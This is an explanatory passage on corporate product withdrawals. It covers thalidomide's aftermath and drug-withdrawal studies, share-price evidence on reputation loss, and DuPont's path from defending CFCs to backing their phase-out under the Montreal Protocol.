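After the news broke, companies and governments everywhere had much the same findings but acted at different speeds. Distillers withdrew thalidomide in Britain within days. Canada acted on 2 March 1962, and some Japanese manufacturers did not stop until 17 May, according to Samel, Albus and colleagues (2019), in *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*. Spain prohibited the drug by ministerial order, also in May, though one history dates the official ban to January 1963.

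Astra, the manufacturer in Sweden, was as reluctant as Grünenthal had been. Reports of the German withdrawal mentioned only the name Contergan, so Swedish doctors and patients, who knew the drug as Neurosedyn or Noxodyn, did not realise that the withdrawal concerned them. The drug harmed more than 100 children in Sweden.

The United States never approved the drug. Richardson-Merrell, an American company, applied to sell it as Kevadon, but Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the material unsatisfactory. The reports of nerve damage helped alert her that this supposedly non-toxic drug might be dangerous, and she asked for data showing that it was safe in pregnancy, which Merrell did not have. She repeatedly postponed the decision despite pressure from the company, which abandoned its application in March 1962.

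The burden of proof mattered more than the quality of the evidence in stopping thalidomide. Kelsey stopped the drug over a predicted harm, partly on the same evidence of nerve damage that had failed to persuade Grünenthal. She didn't have to show that thalidomide harmed fetuses, because American law since 1938 had let the FDA demand evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. West Germany had no such check, so doctors like Voss and Lenz had to make the case against the drug.

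Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm caution against overstating this contrast, since luck also played a part. Canada registered the drug, and Sweden had victims even though the drug had been prescription-only there from the start. Under the same American law, a less stubborn reviewer than Kelsey might have approved it.

Her refusal did not keep the drug out of the country. Merrell sent doctors millions of pills for supposed clinical trials, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. Doctors could legally test drugs on patients without telling them. Ruthenberg describes an Ohio obstetrician, Ray Nulsen, who published an article, written by Merrell's medical director, on using thalidomide in late pregnancy. Nulsen delivered more than a dozen malformed or stillborn babies.

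In October 1962 Congress required companies to follow a procedure for authorising clinical trials and to show that a drug worked before selling it. The trial rules addressed what Merrell had done, but the effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Lawmakers used the scandal to tighten drug regulation well beyond the fault that had caused it.

### The victims and the trial

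Nobody knows exactly how many children thalidomide harmed. Wimmelbücker and Kar put the officially recognised survivors at about 5,000, nearly 3,000 of them in West Germany, and cite an estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 more who were born alive but died young. Miscarriages and stillbirths are uncounted. More than 900 new victims were identified in 1962, after the drug was withdrawn. Many of their mothers must have taken it while it was still on sale, since a woman who took it in November 1961 would have given birth the following summer.

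Prosecutors in Aachen opened an investigation at the end of 1961, but the trial did not begin until May 1968. Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* explained that prosecutors had to prove first that thalidomide had caused the damage and then that Grünenthal's executives were knowingly responsible and negligent. The evidence against the drug had ended sales within a fortnight, but seven years later the defendants still argued that causation was unproven, and experts disputed the evidence in court. The case closed in December 1970 without a verdict.

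Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks into a foundation for the victims, and the government added the same amount. In return, the victims lost the right to sue the company. The firm's share equaled about eight years of Contergan sales at the 1960 rate, which was a heavy penalty, but it came a decade late. The money had run out by 1997. The German government has since raised its total spending to about €1.8 billion, and Grünenthal paid another €50 million in 2009.

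### A use given up, not a substance

Thalidomide returned to use as a leprosy drug because Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Israel, found that it relieved attacks in which the patient's immune system overreacts, causing high fever and skin lesions. It controlled these attacks better than anything else available in the 1960s, though it does not kill the bacteria that cause leprosy. Doctors later began using it to treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

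The evidence of harm had only grown stronger by then, but the potential benefit was greater. A patient with severe leprosy reactions has far more to gain than someone who sleeps badly and could take another pill. Control of the drug had also changed. Under the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety, prescribers check that patients are not pregnant while they take it. Grünenthal therefore mainly gave up one use of thalidomide in 1961, selling it to anybody who wanted a sedative. The company no longer makes the drug, but others do.

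How well such controls work depends on the health system that runs them. Wimmelbücker and Kar found that in India the treating doctors and the manufacturer were mainly responsible for safety until 1986, when the government began to take over distribution to leprosy patients. In Brazil, some patients shared their pills with people who did not know the danger, and a new generation of children was born with the same malformations.

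### Hundreds of other withdrawals

Thalidomide is a single, unusually notorious case. For their 2016 review, Onakpoya and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases for medicines withdrawn anywhere because of side effects. They excluded herbal and non-prescription products, and those whose makers had documented a purely commercial reason for withdrawal. That left 462 medicines, almost all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. For each, they recorded the first published report of the harm, the first withdrawal in any country and the best evidence available before that withdrawal.

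The evidence for withdrawal was usually poor. Case reports and similar studies were the best evidence available for 71% of the drugs, and only 7% of the decisions were supported by randomised trials or systematic reviews. Weak evidence is therefore often enough to end a product. Such withdrawals were not necessarily quick, because in many cases reports accumulated without anyone carrying out a better study. The share of withdrawals based on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group includes only 26 drugs.

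The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, so Grünenthal was comparatively fast. For a quarter of the drugs it was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but this overstates the improvement. A drug launched in 2000 could enter the review only if some country withdrew it within about 14 years, so the slowest recent cases are missing. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the delay did not consistently shorten among the post-1960 drugs, and that side effects discovered sooner after launch did not lead to faster action.

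Even when deaths were reported, drugs were often slow to be withdrawn. A companion study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), examined 95 medicines for which deaths were cited as a reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. The delay had not improved in six decades. It averaged 13 years when the deaths came from overdoses and four years when they occurred at normal doses, perhaps because it is easier to blame the patient for an overdose. Case reports were again the main evidence, for 83% of the medicines. Vioxx, the painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004, was one of the few with trial results.

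Only 43 of the 462 medicines (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 39% were withdrawn in just one country. Among the 95 drugs linked to deaths, 26 were withdrawn everywhere they had been sold, while at least 16 stayed on sale in some countries after two or more others had withdrawn them. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that countries may differ because a side effect is more common in one population than another, a drug is cheaper than the alternatives, or a poor country has less capacity to restrict it.

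These figures are limited as evidence about firms because both reviews include only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. They cannot show how often a firm receives a damaging report and keeps selling indefinitely, so firms' true record is presumably worse than a six-year median. The reviews also do not separate regulators' bans from companies' own decisions, and the stated reasons do not always make the difference clear. For example, when European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, its manufacturer said it had stopped selling the drug for commercial reasons.

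## Reputation: spray cans, customers and investors

American spray cans of the 1970s are a better test of what reputation does by itself than thalidomide is. Companies began removing CFCs from spray cans before any federal rule required it, and before anyone could point to an injury to sue over. Grünenthal may have withdrawn thalidomide because it feared public opinion, but it also faced a threatened ban and the prospect of lawsuits.

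### What counts as reputation loss

A strict measure of reputation loss includes the sales a firm loses when customers desert a dangerous product that is still on sale, or stop buying the firm's other products. It excludes fines, damages, and clean-up and recall costs. It also excludes the sales the firm gives up by withdrawing the dangerous product, since those losses result from the withdrawal itself.

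A bad reputation can cost a firm money when customers buy elsewhere, staff leave or demand higher pay, or investors pay less for its shares. Officials and local residents may also become less cooperative. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of a waste company known for breaking the rules, which could find it more expensive to site its next incinerator. Most of the evidence concerns customers and investors.

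### A prediction about the ozone layer

By the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published a theory of what would happen to those CFCs.

CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to use in a kitchen but also means that nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift upwards for years until they reach the ozone layer, 10 to 20 miles up. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) pulls one oxygen atom off a molecule of ozone (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). When the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine is free again:

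Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine is not used up when it reacts with ozone, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun, so a thinner ozone layer would lead to more skin cancer and more damage to animals and plants.

The evidence against CFCs at the time was a mechanism by which they could cause harm, with no observed case of it. Michael McElroy of Harvard predicted that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). British scientists did not discover the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985.

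### Companies move before the government

In November 1974 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC spray cans immediately. The commission refused the following July, citing insufficient evidence. A federal task force had already put off its own decision until the National Academy of Sciences reported.

On 17 June 1975, Johnson Wax's chief executive, Sam Johnson, announced that the company had removed CFCs from its production lines. Johnson Wax was the fifth-largest American manufacturer of aerosol sprays, according to NJIT. Johnson treated the science as unsettled, saying his own scientists confirmed that ozone depletion "may be possible" as a hypothesis. ISSA's *SC Johnson's Impact on Environmental Leadership* reports that many people thought the move premature.

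The company, now called SC Johnson, explained its decision in a *New York Times* advertisement. Its cans would carry a new label that began "Use with confidence" and promised no fluorocarbons "claimed to harm the ozone layer". SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* says the company did not want to cast doubt on its competitors. The label was likely to do so anyway, since anyone who read it might wonder whether other brands were safe.

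It is hard to say how much of the decision was due to conscience. Johnson Wax replaced CFCs with propane and isobutane, which are among the cheapest gases, and eventually saved millions of dollars. But it removed CFCs from its products worldwide, and SC Johnson (2007) says this forced it out of the aerosol business in several countries that required CFCs. Both accounts come from the company, and it is unclear from either whether Johnson expected the savings when he made the decision.

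Other large consumer goods companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that their departure put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In the same month as Johnson's announcement, Oregon became the first state to ban CFC aerosols. New York required warning labels. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway.

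The agencies issued the final order in March 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October, and companies had to stop filling cans with them two months later. From April 1979, companies could no longer ship the remaining stock between states. The agencies exempted some inhaled medicines, insecticides and other sprays that they considered essential.

The CFCs released from aerosols fell by about 40% before the federal ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Concerned shoppers did not cause all of this drop, because from late 1976 companies could see the ban coming and had good reason to switch early. But Johnson Wax and the first firms to follow it switched without a federal rule requiring them to, and Maxwell and Briscoe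 conclude that the market moved faster than the political system.

### Why refrigerators and European makers escaped

Spray cans were unusually exposed to public opinion. Households bought them often, and a shopper worried about ozone could choose a pump or a different can from the same shelf. The propellant only had to push the contents out, so a cheaper gas would do. The brands also had other products to protect. Johnson Wax, for example, sold floor wax, and a customer who came to distrust its sprays might stop buying the wax too.

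DuPont sold its propellant to these companies and had little contact with shoppers, but it lost those sales when the companies switched. A DuPont spokesman complained that the pace of change left it "without a short-term replacement for aerosol products".

Refrigerator coolant is sealed out of sight, and a family buys a new refrigerator perhaps once a decade. Buyers in the 1970s also had no good alternative to demand, because the replacements DuPont had identified were all too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its CFC rules to other uses, but public interest had waned once the spray cans were gone, even though CFCs leaking from refrigerators did the same damage. DuPont gave up the rest of its CFC business only later, once it had substitutes to sell.

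European producers such as Imperial Chemical Industries kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers sold mainly to nearby markets, and American shoppers could not put pressure on British producers. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the aerosol ban.

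### Measuring the loss in share prices

Economists have tried to measure reputation loss with event studies, which examine how a firm's share price moves when bad news breaks. They subtract the change expected anyway, for example because the whole market fell that day. The remainder, called the abnormal return, is investors' estimate of everything the news will cost the firm. If a company worth $1 billion announces a recall and loses an abnormal 6%, investors expect it to lose $60 million. If carrying out the recall costs $5 million, the other $55 million may be reputation loss, but it also includes any other cost the economist failed to subtract.

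Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied this method to 32 recalls of drugs and medical devices between 1974 and 1982. They usually estimated the direct cost by assuming that every recalled unit had become worthless. Over about two weeks, the firms lost an average of 6.1% of their market value, about twelve times the direct cost. In the five recalls that ended in an indefinite withdrawal, the average loss was 12.2%. Larger firms did not lose a smaller percentage, although one product should make up less of their value. This suggests that investors expected customers to avoid the firms' other products too.

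Jarrell and Peltzman also studied 116 car recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. Shareholders lost about $200 per recalled car, but General Motors spent only about $35 per car on its recalls in 1982.

Not all of these gaps can be reputation loss. Gerard Butters of the Federal Trade Commission pointed out that the study left out payments to victims and sales lost while a product was off the market. Jarrell and Peltzman had checked the payments to victims for one product, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device implicated in the deaths of some users. They estimated that the withdrawal and the lawsuits cost less than a third of what shareholders of its maker, A. H. Robins, had lost. But they assumed the lawsuits would end by 1987. Claims over the device drove Robins into bankruptcy in 1985, so investors may have been pricing in liability all along.

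The car results are weaker still. In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) examined 91 major recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed and found that share prices rebounded about a week after the news, erasing most of the loss. Jarrell and Peltzman had stopped measuring five trading days after each car recall, so they would have missed the rebound. The losses Bromiley and Marcus found were mostly at Chrysler, or in 1977 and 1978, when the government was enforcing the recall law vigorously, so investors seem to have feared the reaction of regulators more than that of customers.

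For a falling share price to deter managers, they also have to take it seriously. Bromiley and Marcus retell the story of a Ford finance officer during the scandal over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Ford's shares fell on the day a court acquitted the company and rose after it announced a quarterly loss. The officer concluded that the stock market was an unreliable measure of the company's performance.

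A recall can also hurt a company's rivals. Jarrell and Peltzman found that competitors lost about 1% of their value in both industries, whereas they should have gained if customers simply moved to a safer brand. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014, reports a brief gain for rivals instead. The evidence on toys fits the older finding. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) found that the toy recalls of 2007 also hurt manufacturers that had recalled nothing. A company that recalled one type of toy did not lose disproportionately on its other types. Toy buyers seem to have blamed the kind of product more than the company, in which case a careful firm can suffer for a careless rival's mistake.

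Even where reputation matters, a firm can lose only a limited amount by damaging it. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* uses recalls and share prices to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value. A firm with the average share of its value in reputation would therefore not give up a product worth a fifth of its value to protect its reputation alone.

### When outsiders bear the harm

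For pollution, by contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much share value as they paid in legal penalties. The following figures come from a summary of the study by the investment firm Mirova. The sample was 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and the first press report of an allegation cut share values by an average of 1.69% over two days. Where penalties were known, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million and clean-up or compliance costs $93.6 million. After these costs, about a fifth of the share loss was left to attribute to reputation, an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero.

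*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, got the same result, and found no significant reputation loss in newer data either. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) found that share prices fell significantly on news of environmental harm between 1980 and 2009. The two findings are compatible, because investors who expect a fine will sell the shares whatever they think of the company.

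| Type of case | Who is harmed | Share of the loss left after known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug recalls | Customers | About 90% |
| Car recalls | Mainly customers | About 80%, before the rebound |
| Fraud against business partners | Customers, suppliers or staff | Over 90% |
| Environmental violations | Mainly outsiders | About 20%, possibly zero |

The fraud figure comes from earlier work by Karpoff and Lott. The recall figures are too high for a fair comparison because they subtract only the direct cost of the recall, while the fraud and pollution figures also subtract legal penalties. Even so, the gap between fraud and pollution is too wide to be explained by differences in method.

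The most likely explanation is that customers punish a firm mainly to protect themselves. Someone who learns that a drug company sold a contaminated batch has a selfish reason to buy elsewhere. Lott and colleagues give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream suffer, but they aren't its customers, and its customers still get good metal parts. The buyers and the people affected are also different when police forces buy facial recognition to scan the public. The same was largely true of DuPont's PFOA, since most buyers of Teflon pans did not drink the water near the West Virginia plant. Shapira and Zingales's assumption that DuPont faced no reputation loss in 1984 therefore looks reasonable.

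Spray cans don't fit this explanation neatly. Ozone loss threatened everyone, including the people who bought the cans, but no shopper could noticeably reduce their own risk of skin cancer by changing deodorant, so shoppers were being asked to protect other people. The low cost probably made the difference. Switching cost shoppers almost nothing and saved Johnson Wax money.

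## Substitutes: how DuPont came to give up CFCs

Outside spray cans, DuPont had no cheap replacement for its CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. It kept making them and for years resisted attempts to restrict them. By the time it promised in 1988 to stop production altogether, it had come to see the substitutes as a better business than CFCs.

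### A promise with a condition

On 30 June 1975, thirteen days after Johnson Wax gave up CFCs, DuPont placed an advertisement in the *New York Times*. In it, the company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some CFCs harmed health by depleting the ozone layer. *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes both the advertisement and a trade magazine's report from the following month, in which DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense".

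The promise committed DuPont to little, because the company kept the right to judge what evidence was good enough. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, to which the chemical industry contributed $3 million to $5 million. A DuPont spokesman estimated that businesses tied to CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

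DuPont was also looking for replacements, and it published its findings in 1980. It later said it had found a number of compounds that were environmentally safe and suitable for some uses of CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the findings less favourably. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, and in 1980 the EPA proposed rules that would end in a complete ban. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The Academy then lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4% in reports published in 1982 and 1983, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in extending the rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

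The lower estimates made it reasonable to worry less about CFCs, but they were a weaker reason to end research that would have given DuPont a substitute to sell if the estimates rose again. The commercial explanation is more convincing, since without a rule the research would have led to a product nobody wanted.

### The hole over Antarctica

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every southern spring. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that later reviewed the measurements, found that more than half of the ozone there had disappeared, with losses of up to 95% between 15 and 20 kilometres above the ground. Existing theory had predicted a slow thinning over many decades.

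In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds traps very cold air over the continent. Clouds form in this air, and reactions on the cloud particles allow chlorine to destroy ozone much faster than it does elsewhere. Scientists had not worked this out in 1985, and they disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural change was causing the ozone loss.

Political pressure grew faster than scientific understanding. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFC production, and the new head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a hole drew public attention that a declining trend could not have.

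Growing world CFC use gave DuPont its own reason to look again. In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of its CFC division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, began to calculate what continued growth would do. Almost every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. The EPA was asking for much more than a freeze, since its officials said only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating.

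In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported worldwide limits. In the signed statement, Joseph Glas, the director of the CFC division, still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But he argued that nobody could say how much growth was safe, and that it might be decades before anyone could. He added that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years, but that neither the market nor government policy had given companies a reason to develop them.

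Maxwell and Briscoe consider this the critical moment of the controversy, more so than the 1988 announcement. If production were limited, customers in growing markets would realize that they might not be able to get CFCs in future, and they would start looking for alternatives. European producers feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough with its substitutes.

A year later, in September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production and imports of the main CFCs from the 1986 level. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) gives the deadline as 1998, though other accounts give 2000. DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for a complete transition, while the EPA wanted ten. The company backed the treaty partly because it expected a purely American law to be stricter. It had also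 lost ground to European producers after the American aerosol ban, and wanted assurance that the treaty would give them no advantage.

### Three weeks in March 1988

Soon after the signing, scientists flew instruments into the ozone hole and detected chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. This was strong evidence that CFCs had caused the hole. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs.

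Heckert refused on 4 March. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 promise, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel issued its findings eleven days later.

More than 100 scientists had worked on the Ozone Trends Panel's review, which reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite measurements. After allowing for natural variation, such as the solar cycle, the panel found that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 at latitudes from 30 to 64 degrees north, where most Americans and Europeans live. Winter losses were 2.3% to 6.2%, and on average exceeded what the models predicted.

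The panel held human-made chlorine primarily responsible for the Antarctic hole, but concluded only that CFCs and other gases might explain some or all of the northern loss. It also rejected earlier satellite reports of a much larger worldwide decline, because they rested on mistaken assumptions about how part of the instruments had deteriorated. The findings still seriously weakened DuPont's position. The company had defended CFCs on the grounds that serious harm lay in the future, but measurements now showed that ozone had already declined over populated countries.

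McFarland was the only member of the panel from industry. As soon as the findings were public, he and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production, because the ozone layer could not recover unless CFC production almost completely stopped. Senior managers accepted the advice in less than a week, and DuPont announced the phase-out on 24 March. It is unclear whether Heckert knew, when he turned down the senators, what the panel was about to report.

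At first DuPont set no date for giving up CFCs, but the Los Angeles Times reported in April (*Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*) that 15 companies using CFCs in foam food containers would sign pledges to replace the chemicals by the end of the year. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas later committed the company to phasing out CFCs completely by the turn of the century.

An open-ended promise was safer for DuPont because its substitutes were not ready. Its main hope was HFC-134a, a coolant that contains no chlorine but still had to pass safety tests. Steed told the Los Angeles Times that a promising replacement for a CFC solvent had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. If HFC-134a failed too, DuPont could lose its lead to Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, or to a foreign company.

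### Why a more expensive chemical was better business

DuPont's most widely used CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had earned it little since the late 1970s. The loss of the aerosol trade had left American producers with more factories than they needed, so they could not raise prices, which stayed flat for more than a decade when adjusted for inflation. DuPont also had to offer its large customers substantial discounts.

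Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. They were difficult to make, and each would require hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few companies could compete. Most buyers could afford the increase, because the coolant was only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner.

An invented example shows how a firm can earn more by selling less. The cost per tonne includes the cost of building the plant.

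| | CFC | Substitute, once a rule ends CFC sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes sold | 100 | 40 |
| Price per tonne | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost per tonne | $970 | $6,000 |
| Profit | $3,000 | $40,000 |

In this example, the firm loses 60% of its volume but makes over 13 times the profit. It is better off stopping even without lawsuits, the threat of a forced exit or reputation loss, because it earns more from the substitute than it gives up.

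But it earns the $40,000 only if its customers cannot buy CFCs. While anyone still sells them for $1,000 a tonne, hardly anyone will pay $7,000 for a substitute. Closing its own CFC plant wouldn't help, because its customers would buy from a rival. The firm needs a rule that binds its rivals as well. Regulation therefore gave DuPont two reasons to stop making CFCs. It could make staying in the business costly, and it would create customers for the replacements.

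### Three explanations

People still argue about DuPont's motives. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a teaching case for business students, asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s and whether its strategy is worth copying.

DuPont said that it followed the science. Heckert said that the company had insisted on evidence instead of speculation, and that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". Another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the decision in the week the company made it. The timing supports their account. Earlier in March 1988, the chairman had refused to stop production, and the most important change between then and the announcement of a phase-out later that month was the new evidence. Without the panel's findings, DuPont would almost certainly not have made that announcement when it did.

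It is less likely that the evidence was enough by itself. When the Academy predicted a 16% ozone loss, DuPont organised against the rules, though it could fairly reply that this was only a forecast. But the 1987 measurements from the Antarctic hole did not persuade Heckert either. Bedsole's account may be accurate, but DuPont could still have had a financial motive, because it had thought through the commercial side in 1986. DuPont officials also understood that the panel's report would bring stricter rules. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that Thomas cited the panel in September 1988 when he said that countries must go beyond the Montreal Protocol. The new evidence made CFCs look more dangerous and also less likely to stay on the market, and nobody can separate the two effects.

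Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont was mainly pursuing its economic interests. On their account, its 1988 announcement only accelerated a move towards substitutes that had begun two years earlier. A manager at the British producer ICI took a similar view at the time, saying it had long been clear that these CFCs would eventually disappear. The best evidence for this explanation is that DuPont dropped its work on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the prospect of regulation faded, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely.

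DuPont probably would not have announced a phase-out in 1988 if it had expected to have nothing to sell afterwards. Its customers owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs, and a treaty let it keep making half as much. The prospect of a substitute was therefore probably decisive too. But DuPont's interest in selling substitutes dated from 1986 and does not explain why the company changed its answer between 4 and 24 March.

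A rule and a possible substitute were not always enough to persuade DuPont, either. When the EPA proposed restrictions on CFCs in 1980, DuPont had candidate substitutes but fought the restrictions anyway. One likely reason is that the EPA could regulate only the American market, whereas the 1987 treaty also covered DuPont's foreign competitors.

Greenpeace's *Du Pont* gives the harshest explanation, describing a strategy of denying the problem, delaying controls, and then dominating the market for replacements while selling the old product to poorer countries. It cites the company's 1979 claim that no ozone depletion had ever been detected, and its 1987 statement to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Glas spoke openly of the "tremendous market potential" that regulation would create.

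This accounts well for the thirteen years between DuPont's promise and its decision, but less well for the decision itself. A company that was only delaying until it had an alternative would have kept funding research on one. CFCs also might not have ended much sooner without DuPont's lobbying. The Academy's lower estimates and the change of government had weakened the EPA's plan, and Maxwell and Briscoe think these were enough to stop it without an industry lobby.

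Greenpeace's strongest point is that when DuPont advertised in April 1992 that it would stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, it promised this only for the "US and other developed countries". The treaty allowed sales elsewhere, but CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released.

DuPont's decision to give up CFCs probably had at least three decisive causes: the panel's evidence, the rules that governments had adopted or were likely to adopt, and the prospect of selling substitutes. Conscience may have influenced some of the people involved, but it isn't needed to explain the decision.

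### Why environmental groups and DuPont wanted the same rule

A ban hurts some producers more than others, and the one with the best replacement can come out ahead. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It also had a strong research organisation and had already spent years working on alternatives. Small producers, especially those in developing countries, were poorly placed to make the new chemicals and stood to lose their business.

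Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Environmental groups wanted less chlorine in the atmosphere, DuPont wanted a market for its substitutes, and a worldwide limit on CFCs served both purposes. DuPont was also a valuable ally because governments were reluctant to restrict a chemical that seemed irreplaceable. They became much less reluctant once DuPont, the largest producer, admitted that substitutes were about five years away.

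DuPont was unusually well prepared to use such an opening. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became its chief executive in 1974, thought that fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. In 1976 he told Heckert, then a senior vice-president, to help Congress and the EPA draft the Toxic Substances Control Act. DuPont could support one law while resisting another that threatened a particular product, as it was then doing with CFCs.

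The two sides of the alliance agreed that CFCs should go, but disagreed about how quickly, what should replace them, and who should keep the profits.

### A smaller gain than DuPont expected

When a government limits the supply of a product that people still need, the price rises, and the companies still allowed to sell it earn more without doing anything new. Environmental groups persuaded Congress to take some of the extra profit from CFC producers through a windfall profits tax.

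Controls on the substitutes were a bigger problem. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone. HCFC-123, for example, does less than 2% as much damage as CFC-12. Environmental groups wanted to ban many HCFCs anyway. DuPont argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage companies from investing in substitutes, and that users would then keep using CFCs for longer. In 1990 Congress adopted limits, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production.

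DuPont also misjudged some of its customers. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont expected to sell them a replacement, but they switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make boards that needed no cleaning. The environmental manager of one of these companies explained, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." Demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 also fell faster than DuPont had forecast.

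These setbacks don't count against the view that DuPont acted out of self-interest, because managers can only decide based on what they expect. But they do show how risky it is to rely on a market that a government has to create, since the government can also tax it, shrink it or close it.

DuPont had invested in substitutes, so an earlier end to CFCs now suited its business. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to bring the American deadline forward. That October, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* reported that the company would stop making CFCs by 1996 and halons, a related group of chemicals used to fight fires, by 1994. DuPont was also responding to new findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected.

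### From CFCs to HFCs

In June 1990 the countries in the Montreal Protocol met in London and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The main obstacle had been the developing countries, which pointed out that industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. But CFC use in developing countries was growing so quickly that the treaty could fail without them. The industrialised countries set up a Multilateral Fund to help pay for the change and promised to make the new technology easier to obtain. They refused to make companies license it, which protected DuPont and the other large producers. Developing countries could go on using CFCs until 2010.

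The fund still operates. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

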